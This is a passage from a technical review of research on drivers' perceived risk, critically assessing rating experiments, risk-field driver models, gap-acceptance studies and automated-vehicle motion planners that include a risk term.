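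The lane changes come closest to a direct test, because some cars moved over smoothly and others hesitated. The type of lane change explained only 0.5% of the variation that the other settings did not explain. A hesitating car also spends six seconds straddling the line, so any increase in perceived risk could come from its position rather than the hesitation itself.

Neither crash consequence nor road curvature was tested, all the roads were motorways, and every neighbouring vehicle was a car. The participants sat at home in front of a screen, where they felt no braking and could not be hurt. Their ratings are good evidence of how visible movements affect judgements of risk, but not of how much feeling the car brake adds to perceived risk, or whether fear of injury would change the ranking of the cues.

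### Learning from recordings of real traffic

Real recordings contain pedestrians, junctions and mixed traffic, which the scripted motorway events lack. In *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, Huang, Yang and Hu (2025) showed 20 licensed drivers 113 clips from nuPlan, a public collection of recordings made by cars in traffic. The drivers held down one of five keys to report how much risk they perceived, and the video played only while they pressed a key.

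Huang and colleagues first use a formula to calculate the risk from each of up to 30 vehicles and 10 pedestrians nearby. Like PODAR, the formula combines an energy term with discounts for time and distance, but it gives more weight to objects the driver can easily see. An object counts fully only if it will enter a zone around the car within four seconds. A neural network then combines the calculated risks over one second and predicts the rating.

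Drivers often rated the same second of video differently. Huang and colleagues kept a rating as a reliable label only if enough drivers had chosen it. The required share ranged from 60% for the riskiest category to 90% for "no risk", and by their counts about 17% of the labels met it. They then used semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They trained the network on the reliable labels, used it to predict the missing ones, added its most confident predictions to the training data and trained it again.

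Huang and colleagues report that the training method raised accuracy from 67.8% to 87.9%. But the lower figure covers all the test labels, while the higher one covers only those on which drivers agreed, which are easier to predict, so the comparison does not show how much the method helped.

The agreed test labels are also uneven, with 184 seconds of "no risk" and only 6 in the riskiest category. Huang and colleagues filled each category up to 184 with artificial examples made from the real ones, so nearly all the test examples in the riskiest category were variations on six seconds of video. On the 218 real labels, a program that always predicted "no risk" would have been right 84% of the time.

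In the same test, the same network identified 88% of the labels correctly with the new formula, 79% with the driving safety field, 77% with PODAR and 65% with inverse time to collision. This is reasonable evidence that a network benefits from more information than time to collision alone, although it can't show which part of the new formula helped.

In *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, De Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023) instead had people rate single photographs taken from a moving car. Object-detection software counted the people in each scene and measured how large other road users appeared. Both measures helped to predict the average rating, as did the car's speed. Unlike in the motorway experiment, people rated scenes as less risky when the car had been going faster, probably because cars go fast on open roads and slowly in crowded streets. A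 network trained on everyday recordings could learn the same association and predict that speeding up makes passengers feel safer, so a network used in a planner would need training data in which speed varies while the scene stays the same.

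## Evidence from steering, braking and riding on tracks and roads

The participants in the online study rated risk at home and could not brake. If perceived risk leads drivers to act, a model of it should also predict when they steer, slow down or take over from an automated car. However, behaviour is harder to interpret than a rating because it also depends on what the driver wants. For example, a driver who is late may accept a gap that frightens them.

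### A simulated driver with a risk threshold

Kolekar and colleagues turned the Driver's Risk Field (DRF) into a simulated driver by adding a desired speed and a risk threshold of the kind Näätänen and Summala proposed. At each moment, the driver's action depends on how its risk and speed compare with the two values:

| | Speed below the desired speed | Speed above the desired speed |
|---|---|---|
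| Risk below the threshold | Speed up and follow the road | Slow down and follow the road |
| Risk above the threshold | Steer just enough to return to the threshold and keep speeding up; if steering is not enough, slow down as well | Slow down and steer for the lowest risk |

The model steers just enough to keep risk below a threshold, because steering for the lowest risk would always return the car to the middle of the lane, which real drivers don't do. A threshold alone makes a simulated car bounce between its limits, so Kolekar and colleagues added a separate rule that turns the car towards the direction of the road ahead. The car's smooth path along the lane therefore comes partly from this rule and not only from the risk field.

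The parameters came from a single volunteer, who drove a simulated track 20 times, ten of them normally and ten at a faster pace. To reproduce the faster laps, Kolekar and colleagues left the field unchanged but raised the threshold from 3,000 to 5,200, in the model's arbitrary units, and the desired speed from 78 to 94 km/h. They assumed that a person told to drive faster perceives risk in the same way but tolerates more of it.

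### Seven scenarios

Kolekar and colleagues then compared the simulated driver with published studies of human driving in seven scenarios:

| Scenario | Simulated driver | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bends with radii of 100 to 400 m | Cut tight bends more and took wide bends faster | Same trends |
| Lanes 2.5 to 4 m wide | Wandered more and drove faster in wide lanes | Same trends |
| Car parked partly in the lane | Moved away and slowed down | Same trends |
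| Parked cars beside the road | Moved away from a row on one side; drove slower between two rows | Same trends, with water instead of cars |
| Following a car | Kept a nearly constant time headway; braked harder when approaching faster | Same trends, but shorter headways |
| Overtaking | Needed more distance, and started at a longer time to collision, when the other car was faster | Same trends |
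| Oncoming traffic | Moved away and slowed down | Moved away; studies disagree about slowing down |

Few driver models cover so many situations with one formula. But to match a trend, the model only had to predict its direction. The simulations of following and overtaking used just two speeds for the other car, so a model with no predictive value would get each of those directions right half the time by chance. Kolekar and colleagues also chose which studies to compare with. Almost any theory in which drivers dislike leaving the road would predict many of the trends, such as slowing down in tight bends and narrow lanes.

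Matching values is harder, as the headway result illustrates. If the simulated driver follows another car at its risk threshold, that car always reaches the same distance $d$ into the field, leaving aside the small risk from the roadside. The field is $v_s t_{la}$ long, so the headway is

$$THW = t_{la} - \frac{d}{v_s}$$

The look-ahead time $t_{la}$ was 3.5 seconds in this fit. With that value, a driver who keeps a headway of 2.0 seconds at 45 km/h would keep nearly the same headway, 2.25 seconds, at 54 km/h, but 2.9 seconds at 108 km/h. In Siebert and colleagues' simulator, the headway at which people began to feel at risk hardly changed with speed, even up to 150 km/h. The DRF driver matches the constant headway only because its simulation was limited to 45 and 54 km/h, which are so close together.

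Two failures come from the threshold and the cost map. After overtaking, the simulated driver does not fully return to its lane, because the map gives the overtaking lane a low cost and the risk is already below the threshold. At an intersection, the simulated driver would speed up because the extra paved area lowers the calculated risk, whereas people slow down because they know that traffic may appear. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding a cost for such places by hand, but that would build in the behaviour the model is supposed to predict.

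### Driving and riding on a test track

The seven scenarios tested the simulated driver's actions but did not test whether its risk values matched the risk people felt. Kolekar and colleagues therefore had eight male Nissan test drivers drive five laps of a test track in Japan and, on another day, ride along for twelve laps while the car drove itself. The track had no moving traffic. It had nine sectors with bends, one with a van parked outside the lane, and two with right-angle intersections.

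For the manual laps, they calculated how much risk each driver had avoided by steering and by slowing down:

$$R_{steer} = R(0, v_{max}) - R(\delta, v_{max}), \qquad R_{speed} = R(0, v_{max}) - R(0, v_s)$$

Here $R$ is the DRF's risk for a given wheel angle and speed, $\delta$ is the driver's actual wheel angle, and $v_{max}$ is the driver's highest speed on that lap. On average, $R_{steer}$ correlated at 0.69 with the size of the steering angle, and $R_{speed}$ correlated at 0.64 with the reduction in speed. The drivers slowed down earlier than the model predicted, which Kolekar and colleagues attribute to the model's three-second look-ahead time.

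These correlations are weak evidence, because each value is calculated partly from the driver's action. $R_{steer}$ is zero when the driver holds the wheel straight, and $R_{speed}$ is zero at top speed, so some positive correlation is almost guaranteed. The study also doesn't compare these values with a simpler predictor, such as the curvature of the road, which would probably predict steering well too.

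The automated laps are more informative because the drivers did not choose the path or the speed. Nissan's safety rules did not allow a hand-held rating device, so the drivers thought aloud. Kolekar and colleagues counted a sector as risky if the driver took over or made a worried comment, such as saying the car was too close to the kerb. They grouped the sectors by the highest DRF value in each and calculated the share of risky sectors in every group. They then averaged these shares over the drivers and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

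In the bends, the share rose from almost zero at the lowest values to nearly 100% at the highest. The fitted curve had an r² of 0.98 for the bends and 0.59 for the parked van. The DRF ranked the bends well, but these figures describe how closely a curve with four adjustable parameters fits 14 averages for the bends and 8 for the van, not how often the model would correctly predict one driver's reaction to one bend.

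The results for intersections were inconclusive because the DRF never gave a high value there. Even so, five of the eight drivers made worried comments or took over at intersections where the calculated risk was in the lowest group. This mismatch would be expected, because the model treats an intersection as wide and therefore safe road.

Kolekar and colleagues had also planned to compare six ways of controlling the car, including the DRF driver, a centreline follower and a replay of manual driving. The car could not reproduce the intended paths and speeds, so they dropped the comparison and did not analyse the questionnaires. The study therefore does not show whether people feel safer in a car that the DRF controls.

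### Speed and position in bends

On the test track, closeness to the kerb raised the calculated risk more than curvature did. The risk was low at the sharpest bend because the car slowed down a lot, and high at a much gentler bend because the car passed close to the kerb. The drivers' comments are consistent with this. In comments that expressed worry, words such as "close", "near" and "left" occurred 105 times, and "curb", "edge" and "stone" 37 times. But speed, curvature and distance from the kerb all changed together, so the sharp bend might have felt much riskier at a higher speed.

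When drivers choose their own speed, many models assume that they accept a fixed lateral acceleration, the sideways push felt in a bend. For a bend of radius $R$, this acceleration is

$$a_y = \frac{v_s^2}{R}$$

A fixed limit on $a_y$ would make speed rise with the square root of the radius. Romano, Godio and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles*, tested this by fitting the exponent $\gamma$ in

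$$v_s = v_0 \left(\frac{R}{R_0}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $v_0$ is the speed in a reference bend of radius $R_0$, here 250 m. A fixed limit requires an exponent of 0.5. In recordings from Volvo trucks on real roads, the exponent was 0.46, and for eight professional truck drivers in a simulator it was 0.23. Both results differ significantly from 0.5, but they differ very unequally in practice. Halving the radius from 250 to 125 m raises the accepted lateral acceleration by about 6% on the road, from 0.92 to 0.97 m/s², and by 45% in the simulator, from 1.1 to 1.6 m/s². A fixed limit is thus a good approximation for the trucks on real roads. Romano and colleagues warn that people judge speed poorly in simulators, which gives a reason to distrust simulator data on bends in particular.

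Car drivers accept more lateral acceleration. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, recorded 62 Germans driving the same car through 49 bends on rural roads. The highest lateral acceleration in a bend averaged 2.56 m/s² for drivers under 25 and 2.35 m/s² for those over 54. In a bend with a radius of 250 m, these values correspond to speeds of 91 and 87 km/h. The difference between the age groups is statistically significant but small.

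The drivers differed more in where they placed the car. Some moved towards the inside of the bend as lateral acceleration increased, while others drifted outwards. On straight stretches, the standard deviation of the car's distance from the lane centre averaged 24 cm, which fits the idea that people accept any position that is good enough. The DRF can represent both ways of taking a bend, depending on which side of its field widens more. But the volunteer's parameters produce only corner cutting, so they can't describe drivers in general.

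The studies by Romano and colleagues and by Haselberger and colleagues are good evidence that curvature affects speed, but they do not establish that perceived risk is the reason. Neither group asked people how risky the bends felt, and a driver may slow down to avoid losing grip, to keep a passenger comfortable or, in a lorry, to stop the load from shifting.

### Turning left in a hurry

Asking for ratings as well as recording behaviour helps with this problem. *Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries* (Bärgman, Smith and Werneke, 2015) reports an experiment in which 22 drivers turned left at an artificial intersection on a Swedish airfield, across the path of an inflatable dummy car approaching at a steady 50 km/h. The experimenters changed the dummy's timing from run to run until they found the smallest gap at which each driver would still turn in front of it. They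 first told the drivers to drive comfortably, then repeated the procedure after telling them to imagine being very late for something like a job interview.

| At the smallest accepted gap | Comfortable | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the turning car leaving the shared area and the oncoming car reaching it (median) | 2.26 s | 1.50 s |
| Highest lateral acceleration (median) | 3.23 m/s² | 4.12 m/s² |
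| Risk rating, from 1 to 15 (mean) | 5.1 | 7.1 |

When the drivers were in a hurry, they accepted shorter gaps and felt more at risk. They were willing to tolerate more risk, as Kolekar and colleagues assumed when they changed only the risk threshold and the driver's speed settings to model the volunteer's faster laps. Even a model that predicted perceived risk perfectly would mispredict the turn unless it also accounted for the hurry.

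Drivers who left longer gaps when comfortable also tended to leave longer gaps when hurried. Comfortable gaps accounted for 57% of the variation in hurried gaps, and the hurried gap was typically about 70% of the comfortable one. These results suggest that some people are fairly consistently more cautious than others.

The size of the change is less certain than its direction, partly because the hurried runs always came last, after drivers had turned in front of a harmless dummy many times. Drivers whose questionnaires showed them to be more law-abiding also accepted shorter gaps in the hurried runs than the others did. Bärgman and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have been more willing to follow the experimenter's instruction. If so, part of the measured effect comes from obedience, and real hurry could change gaps by a different amount.

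### Fitting risk to recorded paths

Researchers can also work backwards, from a recorded path to the risk that would explain it. Jensen, Luster and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, assumed that a driver usually picks actions that lead to low risk with little effort. The probability of an action $u$, such as a certain steering and acceleration, is then

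$$P(u) \propto e^{-\text{risk}(x'_u)\, -\, \text{effort}(u)}$$

where $x'_u$ is the state the car would reach shortly afterwards. Risk is a weighted sum of three terms, for distance from the lane centre, closeness to an obstacle and deviation from a target speed. The fitting procedure finds the weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

Six students drove one-handed along a simulated road at night, past four tyres in their lane. Jensen and colleagues fitted the weights to each student's first two tyres and predicted the path past the other two. After 20 seconds, the median error was 0.8 m and the largest was 1.5 m. However, they measured error as the distance from the predicted position to the nearest point on the student's path, so a prediction far ahead of or behind the student's car could still have zero error. A student who stayed in the 3 m lane was also never far from its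 centre, so predicting that the car would keep to the middle might have done nearly as well, except around the tyres.

Speed was harder to predict, with an average error of 2.5 m/s after 20 seconds. The weight for the target speed was usually zero, even though the students were told to hold that speed. Jensen and colleagues conclude that choosing a speed involves factors besides perceived risk, such as the driver's confidence.

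In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) simulated two merging drivers, each with a plan for their own car and an uncertain belief about the other's movements. In the model, perceived risk is the probability that the cars will collide, and a driver makes a new plan when this probability exceeds a personal threshold.

The simulated drivers kept a following gap, although nobody had programmed one. The gap grew linearly with speed, as it does for people, but it was smaller than the 12 to 23 m that people keep at such speeds. In one simulation, a slight change to the more cautious driver's thresholds made that driver accelerate hard and merge first. The model does not count speed and acceleration as risks, so accelerating ahead was as good a way to avoid a collision as braking. The subject vehicle's own speed may therefore matter even in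 a model that is mainly about other cars.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, fitted a later version to nine pairs of people who controlled the speed of two simulated cars seen from above. The gap at the merge averaged 4.8 m in the model and 4.5 m for the people. In 990 trials each, the model had 29 collisions and the people had 28. With a lower threshold for one driver, the model also reproduced pairs in which that driver did nearly all the work of avoiding a collision.

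Matching these values is stronger evidence than matching the trends in the seven scenarios. However, the study fitted the model and compared it with drivers' behaviour on the same trials, and did not test it on new drivers. The fitted thresholds are also hard to take literally. Before adjustments for who is ahead, they range from 0.49 to 0.74, which would mean that people wait until they think a collision is about as likely as not. The model's risk is more plausibly a convenient quantity for predicting when people act than a measure of how likely they think a collision is.

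### The circularity of inferring risk from behaviour

Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that a trial reveals little about a driver's threshold: if the driver acts, they conclude that the risk exceeded it, and if not, that it didn't. This is a problem for every attempt to infer perceived risk from behaviour alone. Suppose a driver acts when

$$R > R_T$$

Doubling both the risk $R$ and the threshold $R_T$, or squaring both, leaves the behaviour unchanged. A driver who brakes late may perceive little risk or tolerate a lot of it, and the braking looks the same either way. A researcher who infers the risk from late braking and then uses it to explain that braking is only restating the observation.

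The index in *Safety space index (SSI)* (2025) is meant to measure perceived risk in two dimensions, and it improved the correlation with car-following behaviour by 32.2%. Drivers' values clustered around an average of 0.50, which the paper interprets as a target level of risk, as in Wilde's theory. But drivers who reacted only above a threshold could produce a similar cluster when following other cars, because they would spend much of their time near that threshold. Because the index is calculated from traffic data, its steady values show that people drive in a regular way, but not whether they feel any risk.

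*Composite Safety Potential Field for Highway Driving Risk Assessment* calibrates its "subjective" field from the spacing between vehicles in traffic recordings. Such recordings are plentiful, but people also leave space out of habit or because traffic is light. *DRIFT* (2026) scores risk fields by how often drivers who changed lanes moved towards lower risk. Its own field agreed with 89% of lane changes, compared with 82% and 78% for two others. But drivers often change lanes to pass a slower car, and almost any field gives the emptier lane a lower risk, so a high score need not mean that a field matches the risk drivers felt.

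Models based on competing principles can also produce the same behaviour. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) reproduces human reactions to a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that crosses into the lane and a vehicle that fails to yield. Its model minimises free energy, a quantity from neuroscience that is low when events match what a person expects and prefers. The model does not need a separate quantity for perceived risk.

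Predicting new behaviour with parameters from an earlier test is less circular because the prediction can fail. But it still tests only what people do. Separating perceived risk from tolerance requires an independent measure of the feeling, as in Bärgman and colleagues' experiment. The gaps alone could have meant that hurried drivers saw less danger, but the ratings showed that they felt more.

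## Perceived risk in motion planning

The planner, the software that chooses an automated vehicle's path and speed, compares possible movements for the next few seconds. A model of perceived risk lets it estimate how alarming each movement would be before the car makes it. Researchers have built many planners with a risk term, but they have nearly always tested them in simulation, without asking anyone how the drive felt.

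### Cost, limit or reference level

Many of these planners use model predictive control (MPC). *Social-Aware Planning and Control for Automated Vehicles Based on Driving Risk Field* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers first applied MPC in the process industry in the 1980s. The planner predicts where different sequences of steering and acceleration would take the car over the next few seconds, given its current position and speed. An optimiser searches for the sequence with the lowest cost, which is the sum of penalties for undesirable outcomes such as lost time and jerky steering. The car carries out only the first step of this sequence. A fraction of a second later, the planner measures the situation again and repeats the calculation, which corrects for wrong predictions.

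Perceived risk $R$ can enter this calculation in three ways:

- As a cost, risk competes with progress. The planner minimises $(v_{ref} - v_s)^2 + wR$, where $v_{ref}$ is the preferred speed and $w$ sets how much risk counts.
- As a limit, risk rules plans out. The planner minimises $(v_{ref} - v_s)^2$ but rejects every plan with $R > R_{max}$.
- As a reference level, risk is a quantity to hold steady. The planner minimises $(R - R^*)^2$, which brings the risk as close as possible to $R^*$.

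An invented example shows the difference. A car with a preferred speed of $v_{ref} = 15$ m/s (54 km/h) passes a row of parked cars, and its occupants feel a risk of $R = k v_s^2$, where $k$ is larger if the parked cars are closer. With $w = 10$, the cost is lowest at $v_s = v_{ref}/(1 + wk)$. The limit and the reference level are both 4.

| Parked cars | Risk as a cost | Risk as a limit | Risk as a reference level |
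|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the lane ($k$ = 0.01) | 49 km/h, risk 1.9 | 54 km/h, risk 2.3 | 72 km/h, risk 4 |
| Beside the lane ($k$ = 0.04) | 39 km/h, risk 4.6 | 36 km/h, risk 4 | 36 km/h, risk 4 |
| Partly in the lane ($k$ = 0.16) | 21 km/h, risk 5.3 | 18 km/h, risk 4 | 18 km/h, risk 4 |

The planner with a cost slows the car a little even where the risk is low, and it lets the risk exceed 4 where slowing further would take too much time. If the passengers are in a hurry and the preferred speed rises to 72 km/h, this planner passes the cars beside the lane at 51 km/h, with a risk of 8.2, while the planner with a limit still passes them at 36 km/h.

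A planner that holds risk at a reference level drives faster than anyone wanted on an open stretch, only because the risk there is below that level. This approach applies Wilde's risk homeostasis, and it fits badly with Lewis-Evans's finding that people who drove more slowly than they liked felt hardly any less at risk. The simulated driver built on the Driver's Risk Field (DRF) uses a limit on risk instead, and none of the planners described below holds risk at a reference level.

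A strict limit can leave the optimiser with no permitted plan. If another car cuts in, for example, the risk may exceed the limit whatever the subject vehicle does. Engineers therefore often soften the limit to $R \leq R_{max} + \varepsilon$ and add a steep penalty $\rho\varepsilon^2$ for the excess.

A risk model used to set a limit has to be accurate only around that limit, whereas one used as a cost has to be accurate over the whole scale. Using risk as a cost also requires someone to decide how many seconds of travel time one point of risk is worth, because ratings from 0 to 10 don't measure that trade-off.

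### A corridor taken from human drivers

Wei, Romano and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control with Considering Human Driver's Behaviour*, set a limit without calculating risk at all. They recorded where 44 people drove within their lane in a British simulator and left out the outermost 5% on each side. The remaining range became the corridor for the automated car:

| Road | Corridor, measured from the lane centre |
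|---|---|
| Straight | 0.30 m left to 0.50 m right |
| Bend to the right, radius 170 m | 0.23 m left to 0.75 m right |
| Bend to the left, radius 170 m | 0.73 m left to 0.41 m right |
| Straight, with a parked car on the left | 0.99 m to 1.97 m right |

At each step, the planner solves a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly and reliably. The solution is the steering that keeps the car inside the corridor with little turning and sideways movement, while speed stays constant.

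In the simulations, the car began to steer 20 m before a tight bend, whereas a car that follows the centreline turns only at the bend. The published settings do not fully explain this early steering, because the prediction horizon of 1.5 seconds covers only 15 m at the simulated speed. After a short kink in a straight road, the car stayed slightly off-centre and parallel to the lane, as people do. Wei and colleagues argue that a centreline follower's late steering makes people nervous, but nobody experienced or rated either drive.

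The corridor describes where people drove, and Wei and colleagues assume that every position outside it carries more risk than the average driver accepts. But they defined the corridor so that their drivers were outside it 10% of the time. The method also needs new recordings for each kind of road. They had none for a slow vehicle ahead, so they shaped the corridor with Gaussian curves instead.

### Risk to the people in other cars

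Passengers are not the only people whom an automated vehicle can frighten. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the DRF from the position of the other driver. Their planner multiplies the height of that driver's field at the subject vehicle by the impulse of a possible crash:

$$J_{other} = (M_s + M_n)\,|\Delta v| \cdot DRF_{other}$$

For two cars of 2,020 kg and a relative velocity of 5 m/s, the impulse is 20,200 kg·m/s. The consequence therefore accounts for relative velocity, which the DRF itself leaves out. The field's parameters again come from one 25-year-old volunteer.

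The planner then weighs this cost against the subject vehicle's own cost, using an angle $\alpha$ that psychologists call social value orientation:

$$J = \cos\alpha \; J_{self} + \sin\alpha \; J_{other}$$

The other driver's cost counts 1.7 times as much as the car's own at 60°, which Zhang and colleagues call prosocial, and 0.27 times as much at 15°, the egoistic setting. $J_{self}$ comes from contouring control, a form of MPC that rewards progress along a path and penalises distance from it. $J_{self}$ also penalises abrupt steering and acceleration.

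Zhang and colleagues solved the problem with CasADi, a software framework for optimisation, and simulated roundabouts with a radius of 22 m. When another car pushed in from a side road, the prosocial car braked at 1.0 m/s² and let it go first, while the egoistic car accelerated and passed ahead of it. When the other car was already in a two-lane roundabout, the prosocial car started braking 18 m away and stayed at least 8.5 m from it, while the egoistic car started braking 14 m away and came within 3.7 m.

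These differences may not come from the angle, because the prosocial car also had a lower preferred speed (5.0 m/s instead of 6.8 m/s). The angle also controls both the car's concern for others and its incentive to avoid collisions. $J_{self}$ contains no collision risk, so a completely egoistic car would have no reason to avoid a collision. An ordinary MPC planner crashed in the same scenes, but as described it only follows a path within fixed bounds. Its crashes therefore show little more than that a planner needs some term for other vehicles. The study was a simulation and included no ratings from people in either car.

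Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, count the risk from each road user's side. They define risk as expected severity, the average of crash severity $S$ over all the states $x$ in which the vehicles would collide, weighted by their probability density $p$:

$$R = \int_{\text{collision}} S(x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

For example, a 5% chance of a 20 kJ crash and a 1% chance of a 50 kJ crash give a combined risk of 1.5 kJ. The risk can differ between the subject vehicle and the other road user. A cyclist would suffer more in a crash than a driver, and a driver with the subject vehicle in their blind spot has less information about its movements than its planner has about the driver's.

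*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) describes the underlying calculation. It represents each vehicle as a row of circles, an approximation that makes the calculation fast enough for real-time planning and tends to overestimate the risk.

The planner builds on the group's 2023 paper about risk in stochastic and robust path-following control. A robust controller guards against the worst movement the other vehicle could make within set bounds, whereas a stochastic controller weighs possible movements by their probability. The 2026 planner is stochastic, and risk enters it as a cost. With $N$ neighbouring vehicles, a discount $\gamma_t$ for the time step and a weight $w$, its settings are

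$$J_{ego} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{n} \gamma_t R_{s \leftarrow n}, \qquad J_{alt} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{n} \gamma_t R_{n \leftarrow s}, \qquad J_{col} = \frac{J_{ego} + J_{alt}}{2}$$

$R_{s \leftarrow n}$ is the risk to the subject vehicle and $R_{n \leftarrow s}$ is the risk to the neighbouring vehicle. The egoistic planner minimises $R_{s \leftarrow n}$, the altruistic planner minimises $R_{n \leftarrow s}$, and the collective planner minimises their average.

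Tolksdorf and colleagues ran the planners in 683 scenarios at a T-junction, a merging point and an American motorway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk cost for each neighbouring vehicle by 8% to 22% and raised the subject vehicle's by 7% to 9%. At the T-junction, the collective planner typically stopped to let a car pass where the egoistic planner turned in front of it. The altruistic planner gave the highest total risk because it exposed the subject vehicle to high risk without protecting the others much better.

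The collective planner's total risk is low partly because the planner minimises that total. It is more informative that the planner slightly increased the subject vehicle's own risk while reducing the risk for others by more, but this result depends on several simplifications. The other vehicles did not react to the subject vehicle. Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the subject vehicle's movements. They also left out most of the difference in severity between the two sides, because their energy formula did not work well when they reversed the roles.

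The differences in travel efficiency were small. With the collective planner, the average distance covered at the merging point was 94.2 m if other drivers could predict it well and 91.6 m if they could not, compared with 92.6 m with the egoistic planner. No one rode in these vehicles, so it is unknown whether drivers would feel the reduction in risk.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Individualizable Risk Assessment Map for Planning Automated Vehicle Behaviors Respecting Perceived Safety*, draw a map of the risk that another driver would perceive from the subject vehicle at each position $q$:

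$$R(q) = \frac{\exp(-r^T \phi\,\Omega\, r)}{1 + \exp(-\theta\, v_r^T r)}$$

Here $r$ points from the other vehicle to the subject vehicle, $v_r$ is the other vehicle's velocity minus the subject vehicle's, and $\Omega$ sets the basic size of the map. The numerator makes risk fade with distance, and the denominator shifts risk towards an approaching car. When the two velocities are equal, the denominator is 2, so close following still counts as risky. The parameters $\phi$ and $\theta$ vary between drivers, and Park and colleagues assume that cars transmit them to one another.

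They tested the map on a lane change among vehicles from recorded American traffic, once with a steering angle of 2.5° and once with 5°. The map classed the gentler lane change as respectful and the sharper one as a violation. The researchers had chosen both manoeuvres beforehand and used the map only to assess them. The test did not include drivers' accounts of how they would have felt.

### Choosing the lane and the path together

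An ordinary planner first decides whether to change lanes and then plans the path. *Seamless Overtaking Maneuvers for Automated Driving*, by Leng, Yu and colleagues, combines the two steps using hybrid model predictive control (MPC), which represents the lane as an integer and steering and acceleration as continuous variables. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solves for all of them at once. The planner penalises risk and enforces a strict minimum distance to vehicles in the same lane.

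Around each neighbouring vehicle lies a field $U$ made of two Gaussian bell curves, one of them shifted in the direction in which the vehicle is accelerating. Leng and colleagues then reduce the field where that vehicle's driver is likely to be looking:

$$U_{total} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(U + k_{view}\, f_{risk}\, U\right)$$

The factor $k_{view}$ comes from an eye-tracking study in a simulator. Its value is 0.42 for positions ahead of the other driver, who looks through the windscreen most of the time, and 0.88 for positions covered by the right-hand mirror. The factor $f_{risk}$ describes how attention changes during overtaking. When $f_{risk}$ is 1, a position ahead of the other car keeps 71% of its risk and a position in the right-hand mirror keeps 94%. The reduction is based on the idea that drivers make room for a car they have seen.

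That may be sensible for avoiding collisions but wrong for perceived risk. A driver clearly sees a car that cuts in ahead, and may be frightened for that reason.

Leng and colleagues compared their planner with a two-stage MPC planner and with PlanTF, a neural network trained to imitate human driving, on scenes from the nuPlan recordings:

| Result | Hybrid MPC | Two-stage MPC | PlanTF |
|---|---|---|---|
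| Successful runs in 100 lane-change scenes | 87 | 74 | 56 |
| Score for avoiding collisions, same scenes | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.809 |
| Overall score, random scenes | 0.901 | 0.891 | 0.848 |
| Overall score, hard scenes | 0.690 | 0.676 | 0.757 |
| Computing time per step, lane-change scenes | 77 ms | 43 ms | 152 ms |

The hybrid planner completed more lane changes than the two-stage planner without more collisions. The two differ both in the risk field and in how they choose lanes, so the results do not show how much the field contributed. The other cars replayed recorded movements and could not make room for the planner's car, so the comparison could not test the assumption behind the field.

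Leng and colleagues also ran the planner in a real car at a test site in Shanghai, where the car overtook successfully on a two-lane and a three-lane road. A central computer controlled both the car and the surrounding vehicles, so the test involved no other human drivers. They report no ratings from anyone on board.

### Warning a driver who has misread the scene

In driver support, the risk model triggers a warning while a person does the driving. Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, developed such a system at Honda. The model predicts an uncertain position for each vehicle, calculates how much the two distributions overlap at each future moment, and adds up the results:

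$$R(t) = \int_0^{8\,\text{s}} P_{coll}(t+\tau)\, S(\tau)\, d\tau$$

$P_{coll}$ is the overlap, and $S$ is a factor that gives less weight to the distant future.

Unusually, the system models mistakes the driver may have made, such as overlooking a vehicle, misjudging its speed by 4 m/s or misreading where it is going. It first predicts what the driver would do if the mistaken view were correct. The planner it uses, Risk Maps, compares a set of target speeds and picks the one with the lowest sum of risk, lost time and discomfort. The system then calculates the risk of that behaviour in the real scene. It can therefore warn a driver who feels no risk when the actual risk is high.

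The strength of the warning depends on the type of driver, with a weight of 10 for defensive drivers, 1 for normal ones and 0.1 for confident ones. In more than 200 simulations of six kinds of scenario, warnings reached defensive drivers who had made a mistake 1.55 seconds earlier on average than with a model that had no information about the driver. For confident drivers, false alarms disappeared in 28% of the variations, but after a mistake the warning came 0.24 seconds later on average and in one case 7.75 seconds later.

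Puphal and colleagues chose the parameters to give defensive drivers earlier warnings and confident drivers fewer false alarms, so the direction of these results is unsurprising. They also gave the system perfect knowledge of each mistake, which a camera watching the driver's eyes could not provide. No drivers took part, and Puphal and colleagues call for a study with users.

### Learned planners and the absence of PCAD

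Recent planners often learn by trial and error from a reward (reinforcement learning) or use a neural network to predict the outcomes of their actions. Several include a risk term, but it represents collision danger and is not based on people's ratings of perceived risk.

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a risk field to the reward, so that the program gets feedback before a crash as well as after one. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses a Dynamic Risk Field, a different model from the Driver's Risk Field despite the shared abbreviation. The field is part of a safety cost, and training keeps the long-run total of that cost below a limit. Such a limit still allows short moments of very high risk, which affect people's memory of a drive the most.

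*SAFER* (2026) penalizes each candidate plan for its predicted probability of a collision. In one scene with pedestrians and dense traffic, this probability never exceeded 0.003 for the chosen plan, so the penalty had almost no effect. A passenger could easily have felt uneasy in that scene, so a collision penalty cannot be assumed to capture perceived risk.

Other proposals have had even less testing. *MC-Risk* (2026) adds a risk field to the cost function of an MPC planner but leaves driving tests to future work. *EDRF* (2024) demonstrates path planning in a single designed scene with a braking car ahead.

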